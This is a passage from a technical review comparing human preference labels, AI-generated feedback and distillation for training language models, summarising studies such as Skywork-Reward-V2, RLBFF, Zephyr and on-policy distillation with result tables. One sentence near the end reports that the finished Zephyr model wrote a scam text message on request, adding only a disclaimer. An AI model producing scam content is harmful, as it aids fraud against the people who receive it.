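| GPT-4o, with human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All "human" | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The "human" labels in the table's last row appear to be the ones that a reward model had corrected. With the original human labels, the same researchers' win rates were only 51.0% and 59.4%. The method's reward model also matched 89.6% of the HH-RLHF test labels, while a much larger one from Meta matched only 72.0% of the original helpfulness labels. Such high accuracy is hard to explain unless someone had cleaned the test labels too.

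Read this way, the experiment shows that GPT-4o's labels were within two points of the original human labels on both datasets, much as Google had found with PaLM 2, and that cleaner labels were better than either. The experiment used stored labels in place of new annotators' answers, so it shows what a consistent annotator could add by checking the right 6% of pairs. Real annotators would probably make more mistakes on those pairs, because they are the difficult ones.

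How the method uses human labels matters as much as the labels themselves. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 75.7% after five rounds without human labels. Adding human labels alone gave 75.8%, while adding them, repeating them and removing dubious model labels gave 87.7%.

### Training a small model to label the rest

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, divide the work differently. They train a very small language model, with 125 million or 500 million parameters, on 30% of a dataset's human labels. The small model labels the remaining 70%, and a larger model trains on the result. Each pair gets a weight based on the gap between the small model's scores for the two answers:

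weight = 2 · (σ(gap) − 0.5)

A gap of 3 gives a weight of 0.91, a gap of 1 gives 0.46, and a gap of 0.1 gives 0.05, so pairs that the small model barely separates have little effect on training. Afzali and colleagues report that training with these weights beats training on human labels for the same 70%, and that labels for 20% of the data are enough for it to beat a model trained on all the labels.

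This is weaker evidence against human labels than it sounds. The human-labelled runs used ordinary DPO, which treats every pair equally, so the gain could come from giving ambiguous pairs less weight rather than from the source of the labels. A fairer test would apply the same weights to the human labels. The larger models also seem to have started from different points, because each first went through SFT on the answers that its own labels marked as chosen. The score measured improvement over the SFT model, so better human labels could have produced a stronger SFT model that was harder to improve on. A reward model did the scoring, and the researchers ran each experiment once. In UltraFeedback, one of their three datasets, the labels treated as human came from GPT-4.

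### Skywork-Reward-V2: people guiding the curation of 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* applies the same division of labour to a far larger collection. The researchers gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, many labelled by language models, and tried to identify the labels worth keeping.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Annotators checked a small "gold" set under strict rules. They had to verify facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, and they could consult other models but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labelled a larger "silver" set, using prompts that included similar gold examples to show how people had judged them. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set. They then looked for new pairs to label, concentrating on those that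 resembled the model's mistakes. They added eight similar pairs for each gold pair it got wrong, but only one for each gold pair it got right with 90% confidence.

The second stage needed no further human work. The researchers trained another reward model on the gold pairs alone, as a stand-in for the annotators. They used it together with the best reward model from the first stage and the language-model judges to decide which of the remaining labels to trust. They kept 26 million pairs in all. People checked at most 500,000 pairs according to the paper, and probably only about 100,000, which is less than 0.5% of the final set.

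The best 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding the discarded pairs with their labels flipped raised the average to 88.6, which means many of the discarded labels had been the wrong way round. In a spot check, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and 92% of those it flipped.

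#### How much the human part contributed

To measure the human contribution, the researchers repeated the eight rounds with only language models and a reward model choosing the labels. They used an early version of the dataset and averaged scores over several benchmarks.

| Curation after eight rounds | Bad pairs removed | Bad pairs also flipped and reused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | – |
| Models only | 74.2 | 74.5 |
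| Models guided by human labels | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Curation by models alone raised the score two points above that of the uncurated data, and adding human guidance raised it by almost five more. Flipping labels clearly helped only when people had guided the process.

Tests on the first round show where the human contribution came from. Curation by language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, and human curation improved it by 2.3. In another test, the researchers varied what the annotators had to work with:

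| What annotators had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also model-written notes on the task and how to judge it | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full rules | 74.2 |

Labels from people who only read two answers and picked one, as in most preference collections, added 0.4 points. That could be chance, since the three batches of pairs used in this test already differed by up to 0.6 points before the new labelling. Most of the benefit came from people who checked facts and ran code with the help of models, so the whole gain can't be credited to human taste, and the experiment doesn't show that a cheap crowd could reproduce it. It also doesn't show how much a model with the same tools would have achieved, because the judges in the models-only run had no comparable instructions to search and verify.

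### Agreement between models is not accuracy

In a comparison by Jin and colleagues, language models agreed with each other more often than people did. Six models judged the same 300 Chinese pairs that the three doctoral students had labelled. Any two models agreed on 90% to 96% of pairs, compared with 77% to 80% for any two students.

The models may agree partly because they are accurate. GPT-4 agreed with the three students on 79%, 89% and 84% of pairs, which on average is more than the students agreed with each other. But models that learned from similar text can also share biases. If all six preferred longer answers, they would often agree for that reason alone. Adding models to the panel would not correct this bias, just as adding human labels does not correct a bias that annotators share. The prompts in this study came from university subjects, where one answer is often factually better,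 so models might match people less well on matters of taste.

Biases in model judges can be large. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge called RewardAnything on pairs with one correct answer. It chose correctly 77.1% of the time when that answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. Showing each pair in both orders exposes this bias, but not a preference for long or heavily formatted answers. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how training can make such biases worse. A judge rewarded only for naming the right winner can learn to rely on length or formatting and then write plausible criteria to justify its choice.

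Reward models trained on human labels can also be misled by style. NVIDIA trained an ordinary reward model on HelpSteer3's human preferences. It was right on 89.2% of RM-Bench's easy pairs, where style favours the correct answer, but on only 64.2% of the hard pairs, where style favours the wrong one.

A judge may also favour writing like its own, as the reward models in *RewardBench 2* slightly did. This preference could affect AI feedback when the judge scores its own answers. GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback and was also one of the 17 models that wrote them, so about a quarter of the prompts should have an answer from GPT-4. In the dataset that Jin and colleagues released, GPT-4 wrote the prompts, supplied one of the five answers to each, and gave all the labels.

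### When the labeller also marks the exam

The problem is harder to detect when the same model, or a closely related one, also grades the result. Suppose a labelling model gives higher scores to answers with headings. A model trained on its labels uses more headings, and so gets a higher score when the labelling model grades it. Readers can't tell how much of the increase comes from better answers and how much from a closer match to the grader's bias. A model trained on human labels would look worse in this test even if people preferred it.

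The studies described here avoid this to different degrees. Google used human judges, and AlpacaFarm checked its simulated results against human ones. *RLTHF* used OpenAI's GPT-4o for labels and Anthropic's Claude as the judge. This removes the most direct form of the problem, though models from different companies can still both be biased toward longer answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* relies mainly on benchmarks, and its researchers note that most of the benchmark labels come from models or automatic checks. They therefore added a private set of human judgments, on which their 8-billion-parameter reward model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. This check is useful, but the private set may share annotators or rules with the training data.

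### Written criticism as a training signal

A preference label contains very little information. A judge that picks between two answers at random is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of good reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a judge compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge picked the right answer because it was better structured, and called both factually correct, although a human critic had pointed out historical errors in the other answer.

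Models' explanations of their verdicts were compared with the criticism that people had written for HelpSteer3. Among correct verdicts, the explanation was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. An explanation counted as flawed if it missed the main points in the human criticism, so these figures may include some explanations that made valid points the annotators had overlooked.

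Human criticism also makes it easier to check a model's reasoning. In a small test of 49 examples, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when asked directly whether an explanation was sound. When it instead compared the explanation with the main points of the human criticism, it was right 86% of the time.

Wang and colleagues used this comparison as a reward for training judges. A judge gets nothing for a wrong verdict, one point for a right one, and a bonus if its explanation also matches the human criticism. Two judges trained this way, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were more accurate on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs than the same models trained on verdicts alone. Because written criticism is expensive, the researchers also trained a model to predict the bonus for pairs that had no human criticism. They report that this worked about as well as having human criticism for every pair.

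### Turning criticism into criteria: RLBFF

NVIDIA's *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback) instead turns the same human text, HelpSteer3's written feedback, into criteria that a model can judge with a yes or no, such as whether a piece of code has comments. Up to three annotators had commented on each answer. DeepSeek V3 listed the criteria each annotator mentioned and whether the answer met them, quoting the passage that supported each one. The researchers kept only criteria that all three annotators had raised in similar words, which cut 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked 126 of the extractions, and their majority view matched 88.9% of them.

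A reward model then learned to predict "yes" or "no" for whether an answer meets a given criterion. Its score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The comparison below uses the same starting model, prompts and answers throughout.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference labels (Bradley-Terry) | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Many criteria, with a suitable one chosen for each part of the test | 83.6 | 76.3 |
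| Many criteria, but "accuracy of information" used for every test | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| One criterion, helpfulness, in training | 79.9 | 71.4 |

The second row overstates what the human text added, because someone had to choose a criterion for each part of the test, and the ordinary reward model received no such hint. Using one criterion throughout is fairer and still leaves a gain of 3.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.0 on JudgeBench. The improvement was greatest on the hard RM-Bench pairs, where style favoured the wrong answer. The full method scored 80.5 on those pairs, compared with 64.2 for ordinary labels.

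Wang and colleagues also used the criteria to train the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. Its score on a newer, harder version of Arena Hard rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with a rise to 47.5 with the ordinary reward model. However, the two runs differed in more than their human data, because the criteria-based judge reasoned at length before answering, while the ordinary reward model gave a score immediately.

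*RIGHTDIFF* uses less human input. It relies only on the labels already stored in its source datasets, and some of those datasets took their labels from models. A large model compares two answers and lists the differences that matter. It then writes criteria from that list without seeing the answers again, so that it can't tailor them to the answer it prefers. Chen and colleagues keep the result only if the model's final verdict matches the stored label. If that label is wrong, they would discard sound criteria and keep bad ones that support it.

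### Subjective and specialist judgments

People still have an advantage over models as judges, most clearly where an answer can't be checked. Skywork's researchers combined all the language models they had used for labelling, including OpenAI's o3, into one judge and compared it with their best reward model. The combined judge scored higher on both benchmarks that test correctness (89.6 against 87.2, and 87.8 against 83.4) but lower on the test of real human preferences (75.7 against 79.8). The reward model had learned mostly from labels given by models, but people had guided the selection of those labels.

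NVIDIA found a similar pattern with PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs on which all three annotators had agreed about qualities such as clarity, repetition and relevance. Judges that reasoned before answering scored at most 83.8, while reward models that gave an immediate score, all trained on human feedback, scored from 87.5 to 91.6. The researchers suspect that reasoning models concentrate on correctness because their earlier training in mathematics and code rewarded mainly that. All the judges in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

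There is less evidence on specialists. None of these experiments trained one model on specialists' labels and another on a language model's labels for the same pairs. Specialists can also disagree with each other, as the three psychiatrists did about mental-health answers. They may still be necessary when a company tunes a model on confidential documents, because, as *RLTHF* notes, the company's own experts may be the only people allowed to see all the data. The outside engineers who write the labelling model's instructions then can't look at the difficult cases, so the experts have to find and correct that model's mistakes.

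## Training experiments: feedback-based tuning against distillation from stronger models

A strong model that can label answers can usually write them too, so a developer can have it either compare the student model's answers or write answers for the student to copy. Which works better depends largely on how much weaker the student is than the strong model.

### Why labels and examples teach different things

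Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one good and one bad, and the student model gives the good one 20% of the time. If a developer samples two answers from the student, the chance of getting one of each is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. The remaining pairs contain two bad answers (64%) or two good ones (4%), and the student learns nothing from labels on these pairs. From 1,000 prompts, the developer would get about 320 useful labels by comparing answers, or 1,000 good examples by distilling from a teacher model that always gives the good answer.

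The difference grows as the good answer becomes rarer. If the student gives it 1% of the time, only about 2% of pairs are useful, and if the student never gives it, none are. Sampling more answers per prompt helps, but the developer has to pay to generate and label them. With four answers, the student that is right 20% of the time produces at least one good and one bad answer for 59% of prompts.

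Suppose the student and the teacher both give the good answer 80% of the time. Copying the teacher then trains the student towards the 80% it already reaches. But 32% of pairs of the student's own answers contain one good and one bad answer, and labels on those pairs can push the student past the teacher. Under the RLHF objective, the best possible model multiplies the student's odds of giving the good answer by e^(score gap/β). If the judge prefers the good answer only 57% of the time, the score gap is about 0.3. With β at 0.1, the odds rise from 4:1 to about 80:1, which is a 99% chance of giving the good answer.

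By the same formula, the weaker student would improve from 20% to 83%, so labels can help weak students too. But good answers must appear in the samples often enough for a reward model to learn what makes them good.

### The strong model as critic or as teacher

Sharma and colleagues ran the central early test comparing feedback-based tuning with distillation. They trained base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek, using about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude served as teachers, and GPT-4 or Claude served as the critic.

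The two-step runs used 10% of the prompts for SFT, because Llama 7B improved little when SFT covered more of them. For each of the other prompts, the researchers paired a teacher's answer with one from the student, which worked better than pairing two student answers. The critic picked the better one, and the student trained on the result with DPO. The runs with SFT alone used all the prompts. With GPT-4 as critic, the main runs compare as follows:

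| Run | First 10% of prompts | Other 90% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5's answers | GPT-3.5's answers | baseline |
| Copy GPT-3.5, then feedback | GPT-3.5's answers | pairs with GPT-4's labels | better, in some cases by over 10 points |
| Copy GPT-4 | GPT-4's answers | GPT-4's answers | as good as the row above, or better |
| Copy GPT-4, then feedback | GPT-4's answers | pairs with GPT-4's labels | little or no better than copying GPT-4 |

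The results are win rates on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Training on the critic's feedback clearly improved models first trained on GPT-3.5's answers, except for Llama 7B, which gained much less. But for every base model, training only on the critic's own answers matched or beat this two-step method. The pattern was the same when Claude was both teacher and critic, and in that case Llama 7B scored lower with the two-step method than with training on Claude's answers alone.

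Sharma and colleagues conclude that much of the reported benefit of AI feedback came from compensating for a weak teacher in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Popular SFT datasets contained GPT-3.5's answers, while the feedback labels came from the stronger GPT-4.

The critic also judged the finished models, using the same instructions as in training. This should have favoured the students trained on its labels, which makes the success of plain copying more surprising. But a model may also rate writing like its own more highly, which would favour students that had copied it. No people judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show which models users would prefer.

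The researchers also swapped the students' preference data. Llama 7B had a win rate of 45.0% with pairs built from its own answers and 47.6% with pairs built from Mistral 7B's. Mistral had a win rate of 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's. The swap changed each win rate by about the size of the statistical error, so the choice of base model mattered far more than which model's answers the critic had compared.

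#### The proposed mechanism

To explain the result, Sharma and colleagues simulated a prompt with 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. One model was trained to imitate 500,000 of the teacher's answers. Another was trained on 500,000 pairs of the student's answers, labeled according to their true quality. The first model's answers were better on average but varied more.

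The preference labels did not close the gap because the pairs contained almost no excellent answers. A smaller β would let the model move further from its starting point, but in practice the reward model is unreliable there. If the student had sometimes written answers above the 80th percentile, training on feedback could have made it better than the teacher.

This doesn't fully explain the last row of the table, because the student in that run was trained on pairs that each included a strong answer from GPT-4. A simpler explanation is that repeatedly choosing GPT-4's answer over the student's teaches the student much the same thing as copying GPT-4's answer.

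#### Why the result may not apply to people

Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that SFT can also replace human feedback. People may lack the time, incentive or knowledge to write thousands of detailed answers well. Judging answers is easier, so people's judgments are often better than the answers they write. GPT-4's feedback helped models trained on GPT-3.5's answers for the same reason, since the feedback was better than the examples. The researchers note that RLHF's advantage over SFT on human-written answers is well documented.

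That argument concerns people as writers and people as judges. It leaves open how human labels compare with answers written by a strong model.

### Zephyr: when preferring an answer beats copying it

A few months earlier, *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face, 2023) had tuned Mistral 7B without new human labels, using a recipe that was widely used. It began with SFT on chats written by GPT-3.5, then applied DPO to UltraFeedback, which has scores from the stronger GPT-4 for four answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and a random one of the other three became the rejected one. Training took a few hours on 16 GPUs.

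| Training | MT-Bench, 1 to 10 | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on GPT-3.5's chats | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on GPT-3.5's chats, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| The same, with three passes of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

Without supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model never learned the format of a conversation and kept writing the markers that separate speakers. With SFT, one pass of direct preference optimization (DPO) added 0.36 points on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions, but its gain on AlpacaEval was within the statistical error. GPT-4 graded both tests.

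The third and fourth rows, which use the same chosen answers, are the most informative. Training the model to copy those answers made it worse, while training it to prefer them to the alternatives made it better. This is compatible with what Sharma and colleagues found, because most UltraFeedback prompts had no answer from GPT-4, so copying the best answers was not the same as copying GPT-4.

Zephyr also scored higher on MT-Bench than Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model (6.86), which Meta had trained on more than a million human comparisons. Llama 2 scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval (92.7%). These results are poor evidence that AI feedback works better than human feedback. Zephyr had a newer base model, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is biased towards models distilled from it. They also ignored safety, to which Meta devoted part of its data.

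### Learning from the gap between two weak answers

If the contrast between two answers can matter more than the chosen answer itself, pairs of mediocre answers should still be useful. To test this, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. The model averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before tuning, 56.1 after training to copy the chosen answers, and 64.5 after DPO on the same pairs.

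A toy experiment shows the difference more clearly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. Training it to copy answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO with the preference reversed lowered the original average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs in which both answers had three headings left it almost unchanged, at 6.1.

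SFT moves a model towards the quality of its examples, even when the model is already better than they are. DPO moves the model in the direction from the rejected answer to the chosen one, but the pair doesn't show how far to go. The model can therefore become better than both answers, but a slight preference for lists in the data can also lead it to use them everywhere.

#### Matching the Tülu 3 data

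Geng and colleagues then tried to replace the preference data for the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. For the original data, the Allen Institute for AI had collected answers to 271,000 prompts from many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and spent about $10,000 to have GPT-4o score the answers. For the replacement, a small model and an even smaller one from the same family answered every prompt. This data needed no labels because the larger model's answer always counted as the better one.

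| Preference data for DPO | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |

The best of three replacement datasets beat the original by 0.4 points, effectively a tie, while the other two fell short by 1.9 and 3.7 points. When GPT-4o relabelled the best replacement, its labels matched those from the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and training on its labels gave a similar score of 62.9. The recipe also performed about as well as the original preference data for OLMo 2, another open model, scoring 55.0 against 54.8.

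The small Qwen model averaged 57.5 across the benchmarks, about the same as the SFT model, but it scored 63.1 on the mathematics test MATH, where the SFT model scored 31.2. Some of the SFT model's improvement to 42.6 on MATH after training could therefore be ordinary distillation. The Llama pairs are clearer evidence because Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the SFT model scored 76.0. Training on the Llama pairs raised the SFT model's score to 81.5.

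#### How large the gap should be

Geng and colleagues next built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated samples of the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers mattered until it reached the student's own level, and made little difference beyond that.

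Two datasets made the student worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from models with 32 or 14 billion parameters. Training lowered the probability of both answers in these pairs. The researchers suspect this discouraged good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than what the student could write.

#### Why the gap carries information

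The DPO loss depends on the difference between two answers, so whatever they have in common largely cancels out. Suppose two weak models solve a word problem. Both write clumsily and leave out the units, but only the larger one shows its working. SFT on the larger model's answer teaches the student all three habits, while DPO that prefers this answer to the smaller model's mainly teaches it to show its working.

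Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier. They measure each model's strength by α, which is 1 when the model points in exactly the right direction and 0 when its direction is unrelated to the right one. The useful signal is

(α of the chosen answers' model − α of the rejected answers' model) × (1 − α₀²)

where α₀ is the student's strength. With values of 0.3 and 0.1 for the two weak models and 0.6 for the student, the signal is 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128. It is positive even though the student is stronger than both. Training works if this signal outweighs the errors in the pairs that happen to reinforce the student's own errors. In a model with many parameters, unrelated errors rarely line up that way. Language models learn from similar text, however, so their errors may be less independent than the proof assumes.

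DPO on the 3-billion-parameter model's answers also helped more than SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers. This seems to contradict the finding that copying a strong teacher is enough, but the two experiments started from different kinds of model. Sharma and colleagues started from base models, which had much to learn from good examples. Tülu's SFT model had already been trained to copy answers from people and strong models, so further SFT had less to add.

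### The limits of imitation

Training a model on a stronger model's answers can also make it look better than it is. In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT conversations and reported that these models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text from ChatGPT.

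About 70 crowdworkers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal or better. The students had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT used a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time and the best-trained student 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. GPT-4 judged 57% of the base model's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 98% of the student's.

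Knowledge did not follow. The next table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitation works for a narrow task but not for a teacher's full range of abilities, and that open developers should build better base models instead. The test's scoring may explain part of the pattern, because it requires an exact match with a short reference answer. A model trained on conversations learns to write paragraphs, while one trained on the factual questions learns to answer in a few words. The 6,000 examples are unlikely to have supplied many of the facts in the test, so they probably helped the models express facts they had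 already learned. But training on the broad conversations also didn't improve scores on coding and general knowledge, so the format of one test can't explain the whole result.

#### What later results changed

Later student models gained real ability from their teachers. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers from its reasoning model R1, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for both models. The report also covers Qwen3-14B, which learned from larger Qwen3 models, partly through on-policy distillation. Qwen3-32B was one of its two possible teachers.

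| Test | R1 (teacher) | R1's 32B student | Qwen3-32B (teacher) | Qwen3-14B (student) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 79.8 | 72.6 | 81.4 | 79.3 |
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 70.0 | 49.6 | 72.9 | 70.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 64.3 | 54.5 | 65.7 | 63.5 |
| Arena Hard, difficult requests | 92.3 | 60.8 | 93.8 | 91.7 |
| Creative Writing | 85.5 | 55.0 | 81.0 | 80.3 |

R1's student scored within about seven points of its teacher on the 2024 mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model from the student's own generation, scored 18.9 on the same test. But the student trailed R1 by more than 30 points on difficult requests and creative writing. This reverses the pattern of 2023, when students learned the style of good answers without the substance. It fits the narrower claim that students improve at what their training data covers, since R1's strength was long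 written reasoning about problems with definite answers.

Qwen3-14B stayed within about three points of Qwen3-32B on all five tests. It had a newer base model and a teacher from the same family, so its better results can't be due to the method alone. The advice to build better base models has held up well. Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter base model scored 60.8 on MATH, compared with 20.5 for the Llama 3 base model of the same size.

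### On-policy distillation

A student that only copies its teacher's solutions never learns how to continue after its own mistakes, such as an arithmetic slip in the third line. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates, for each token, the probability that it would have written that token at that point.
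3. Training raises the probability of tokens that the teacher considers more likely than the student does, and lowers the probability of those it considers less likely.

The quantity to minimize is the reverse KL divergence. It is the average, over answers the student writes, of

sum over tokens of [log π(token) − log q(token)]

where π is the student's probability and q the teacher's, both given the prompt and the answer so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the token adds log(0.5/0.05) = 2.30 to the sum, and training makes it less likely. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8, it adds −1.39, and training makes it more likely.

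The divergence is called "reverse" because it averages over the student's answers, whereas ordinary distillation averages over the teacher's. The direction matters when the student is too small to copy everything. Suppose the teacher uses each of two good methods half the time, and the student always uses one of them. The reverse divergence is only log 2 (about 0.69), but the forward divergence is infinite because the student never uses the teacher's other method. Minimizing reverse divergence therefore lets a small student learn one method well instead of half-learning both, though its answers may be less varied.

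Each answer also yields far more information than a preference label, since a 500-token answer receives 500 scores, which show roughly where it went wrong. The method requires the teacher's probabilities, which a developer can calculate if the teacher is open-weight, but companies that sell access to closed models often return only text.

Developers usually start with ordinary distillation so that the student's answers are good enough for the teacher to score sensibly. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) describes a typical setup. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters first trained on 20,000 solutions from a 30-billion-parameter teacher. It then wrote four answers to each of 50,000 other prompts and learned from the teacher's scores.

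#### Qwen3's comparison with reinforcement learning

Qwen's developers used the same two stages for their smaller models and also compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Distillation reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap equals about two problems, although averaging over 64 attempts at each problem reduces the effect of chance. The tenfold difference in GPU hours is more convincing than the difference in scores.

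That figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning. The largest Qwen3 model improved from 70.1 to 85.1 on the same test during 170 steps of this training. The comparison therefore shows that, once a large model has been trained, a small model can learn its abilities through distillation with less compute than through reinforcement learning.

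It also provides very little evidence about human feedback. The teachers' reinforcement learning on reasoning used 3,995 problems with answers that a program could check, and it needed no annotators. At a later stage, Qwen's developers trained a reward model on human preferences to make the large models more helpful and engaging. The small models learned from those preferences only through their teachers, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* doesn't include a run that trained a small model on them directly.

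#### Results from 2026

Some newer distillation methods don't need a larger teacher. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher can be the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as the verified answer to a problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites comparisons in which this method matched GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on reasoning tasks with 7 to 10 times fewer training steps. It used 50 to 100 times less computation, partly because the texts were shorter and the batches smaller. The comparison was again with reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

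Other methods are meant to make the student better than its teacher. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) extrapolates the teacher's signal instead of matching it, and one version uses the difference between the teacher before and after reinforcement learning. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the same kind of difference in a weaker model to train a stronger one. Both resemble learning from pairs of weak answers, because the direction of an improvement can help even a model that is already better.

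On-policy distillation can also fail. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) lists several reasons. A teacher's scores can be unreliable when the student's text contains mistakes the teacher would never make. A low score for a token makes the student less likely to produce it but doesn't identify a better one. A student can also match its teacher more closely on individual tokens without solving more problems.

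### What students inherit

Distilled models pick up their teachers' habits along with their abilities. Tunstall and colleagues first trained Zephyr on all 1.47 million of the GPT-3.5 dialogues. The model capitalized words incorrectly and began answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. They traced both habits to the data, corrected the capitalization, which was wrong in about 5% of the dialogues, and kept only about 200,000 examples.

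A student model can also learn from its teacher to refuse requests. Gudibande and colleagues found that their models wrote less toxic text when trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because the models learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. OpenAI had deliberately trained ChatGPT to do this, so the student models' developers got the benefit without paying annotators. They also adopted OpenAI's judgment of which requests to refuse, though they had not seen the instructions behind it.

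What a model inherits through distillation depends on what its training examples contain. Zephyr's developers filtered their dialogues for helpfulness and did not train the model on harmful requests. When they asked the finished model for a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer.

A student model may repeat its teacher's false statements or learn to make up its own. If a teacher correctly gives the date of an obscure battle that the student's base model has never encountered, SFT trains the student to state a date it has no basis for. Gudibande and colleagues warn that this amounts to training the model to guess. In one of their examples, a student explained the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms in the same format as ChatGPT, with an introduction, a list and a summary. The student's explanation was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

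Preference pairs from two models in one family should pass on fewer of the models' shared habits, because these appear in both the chosen and rejected answers and largely cancel out. A habit that is more common in the chosen answers can instead grow, as the bold headings did. On-policy distillation protects less against passing on habits because it trains the student to match the teacher's token probabilities, which include the teacher's verbal habits.

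### Human feedback and distillation on equal terms

*Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. It compared two ways of training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with the same human-rated data, HelpSteer2. In the first, the small model learned from the preference pairs directly, through DPO. In the second, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned from the pairs and then taught the small one.

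The teaching method, ADPA, compares the 8-billion-parameter model before and after its preference training. For each token, it calculates

log(probability after preference training / probability before)

A positive value means learning from human preferences made the teacher more likely to produce that token. The student generates answers and learns to produce tokens with high values. An extended version, ADPA+, first trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities on both chosen and rejected answers.

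| Model | MT-Bench, 1 to 10 | Win rate against the ADPA student |
|---|---|---|
| Student before preference training | 3.29 | 36.8% |
| Student with DPO | 3.38 | 39.3% |
| Student with WPO, a DPO variant without a teacher | 3.51 | 48.7% |
| Student with ADPA | 3.62 | 50.0% |
| Student with ADPA+ | 3.99 | 60.9% |
| Teacher | 6.38 | 90.3% |

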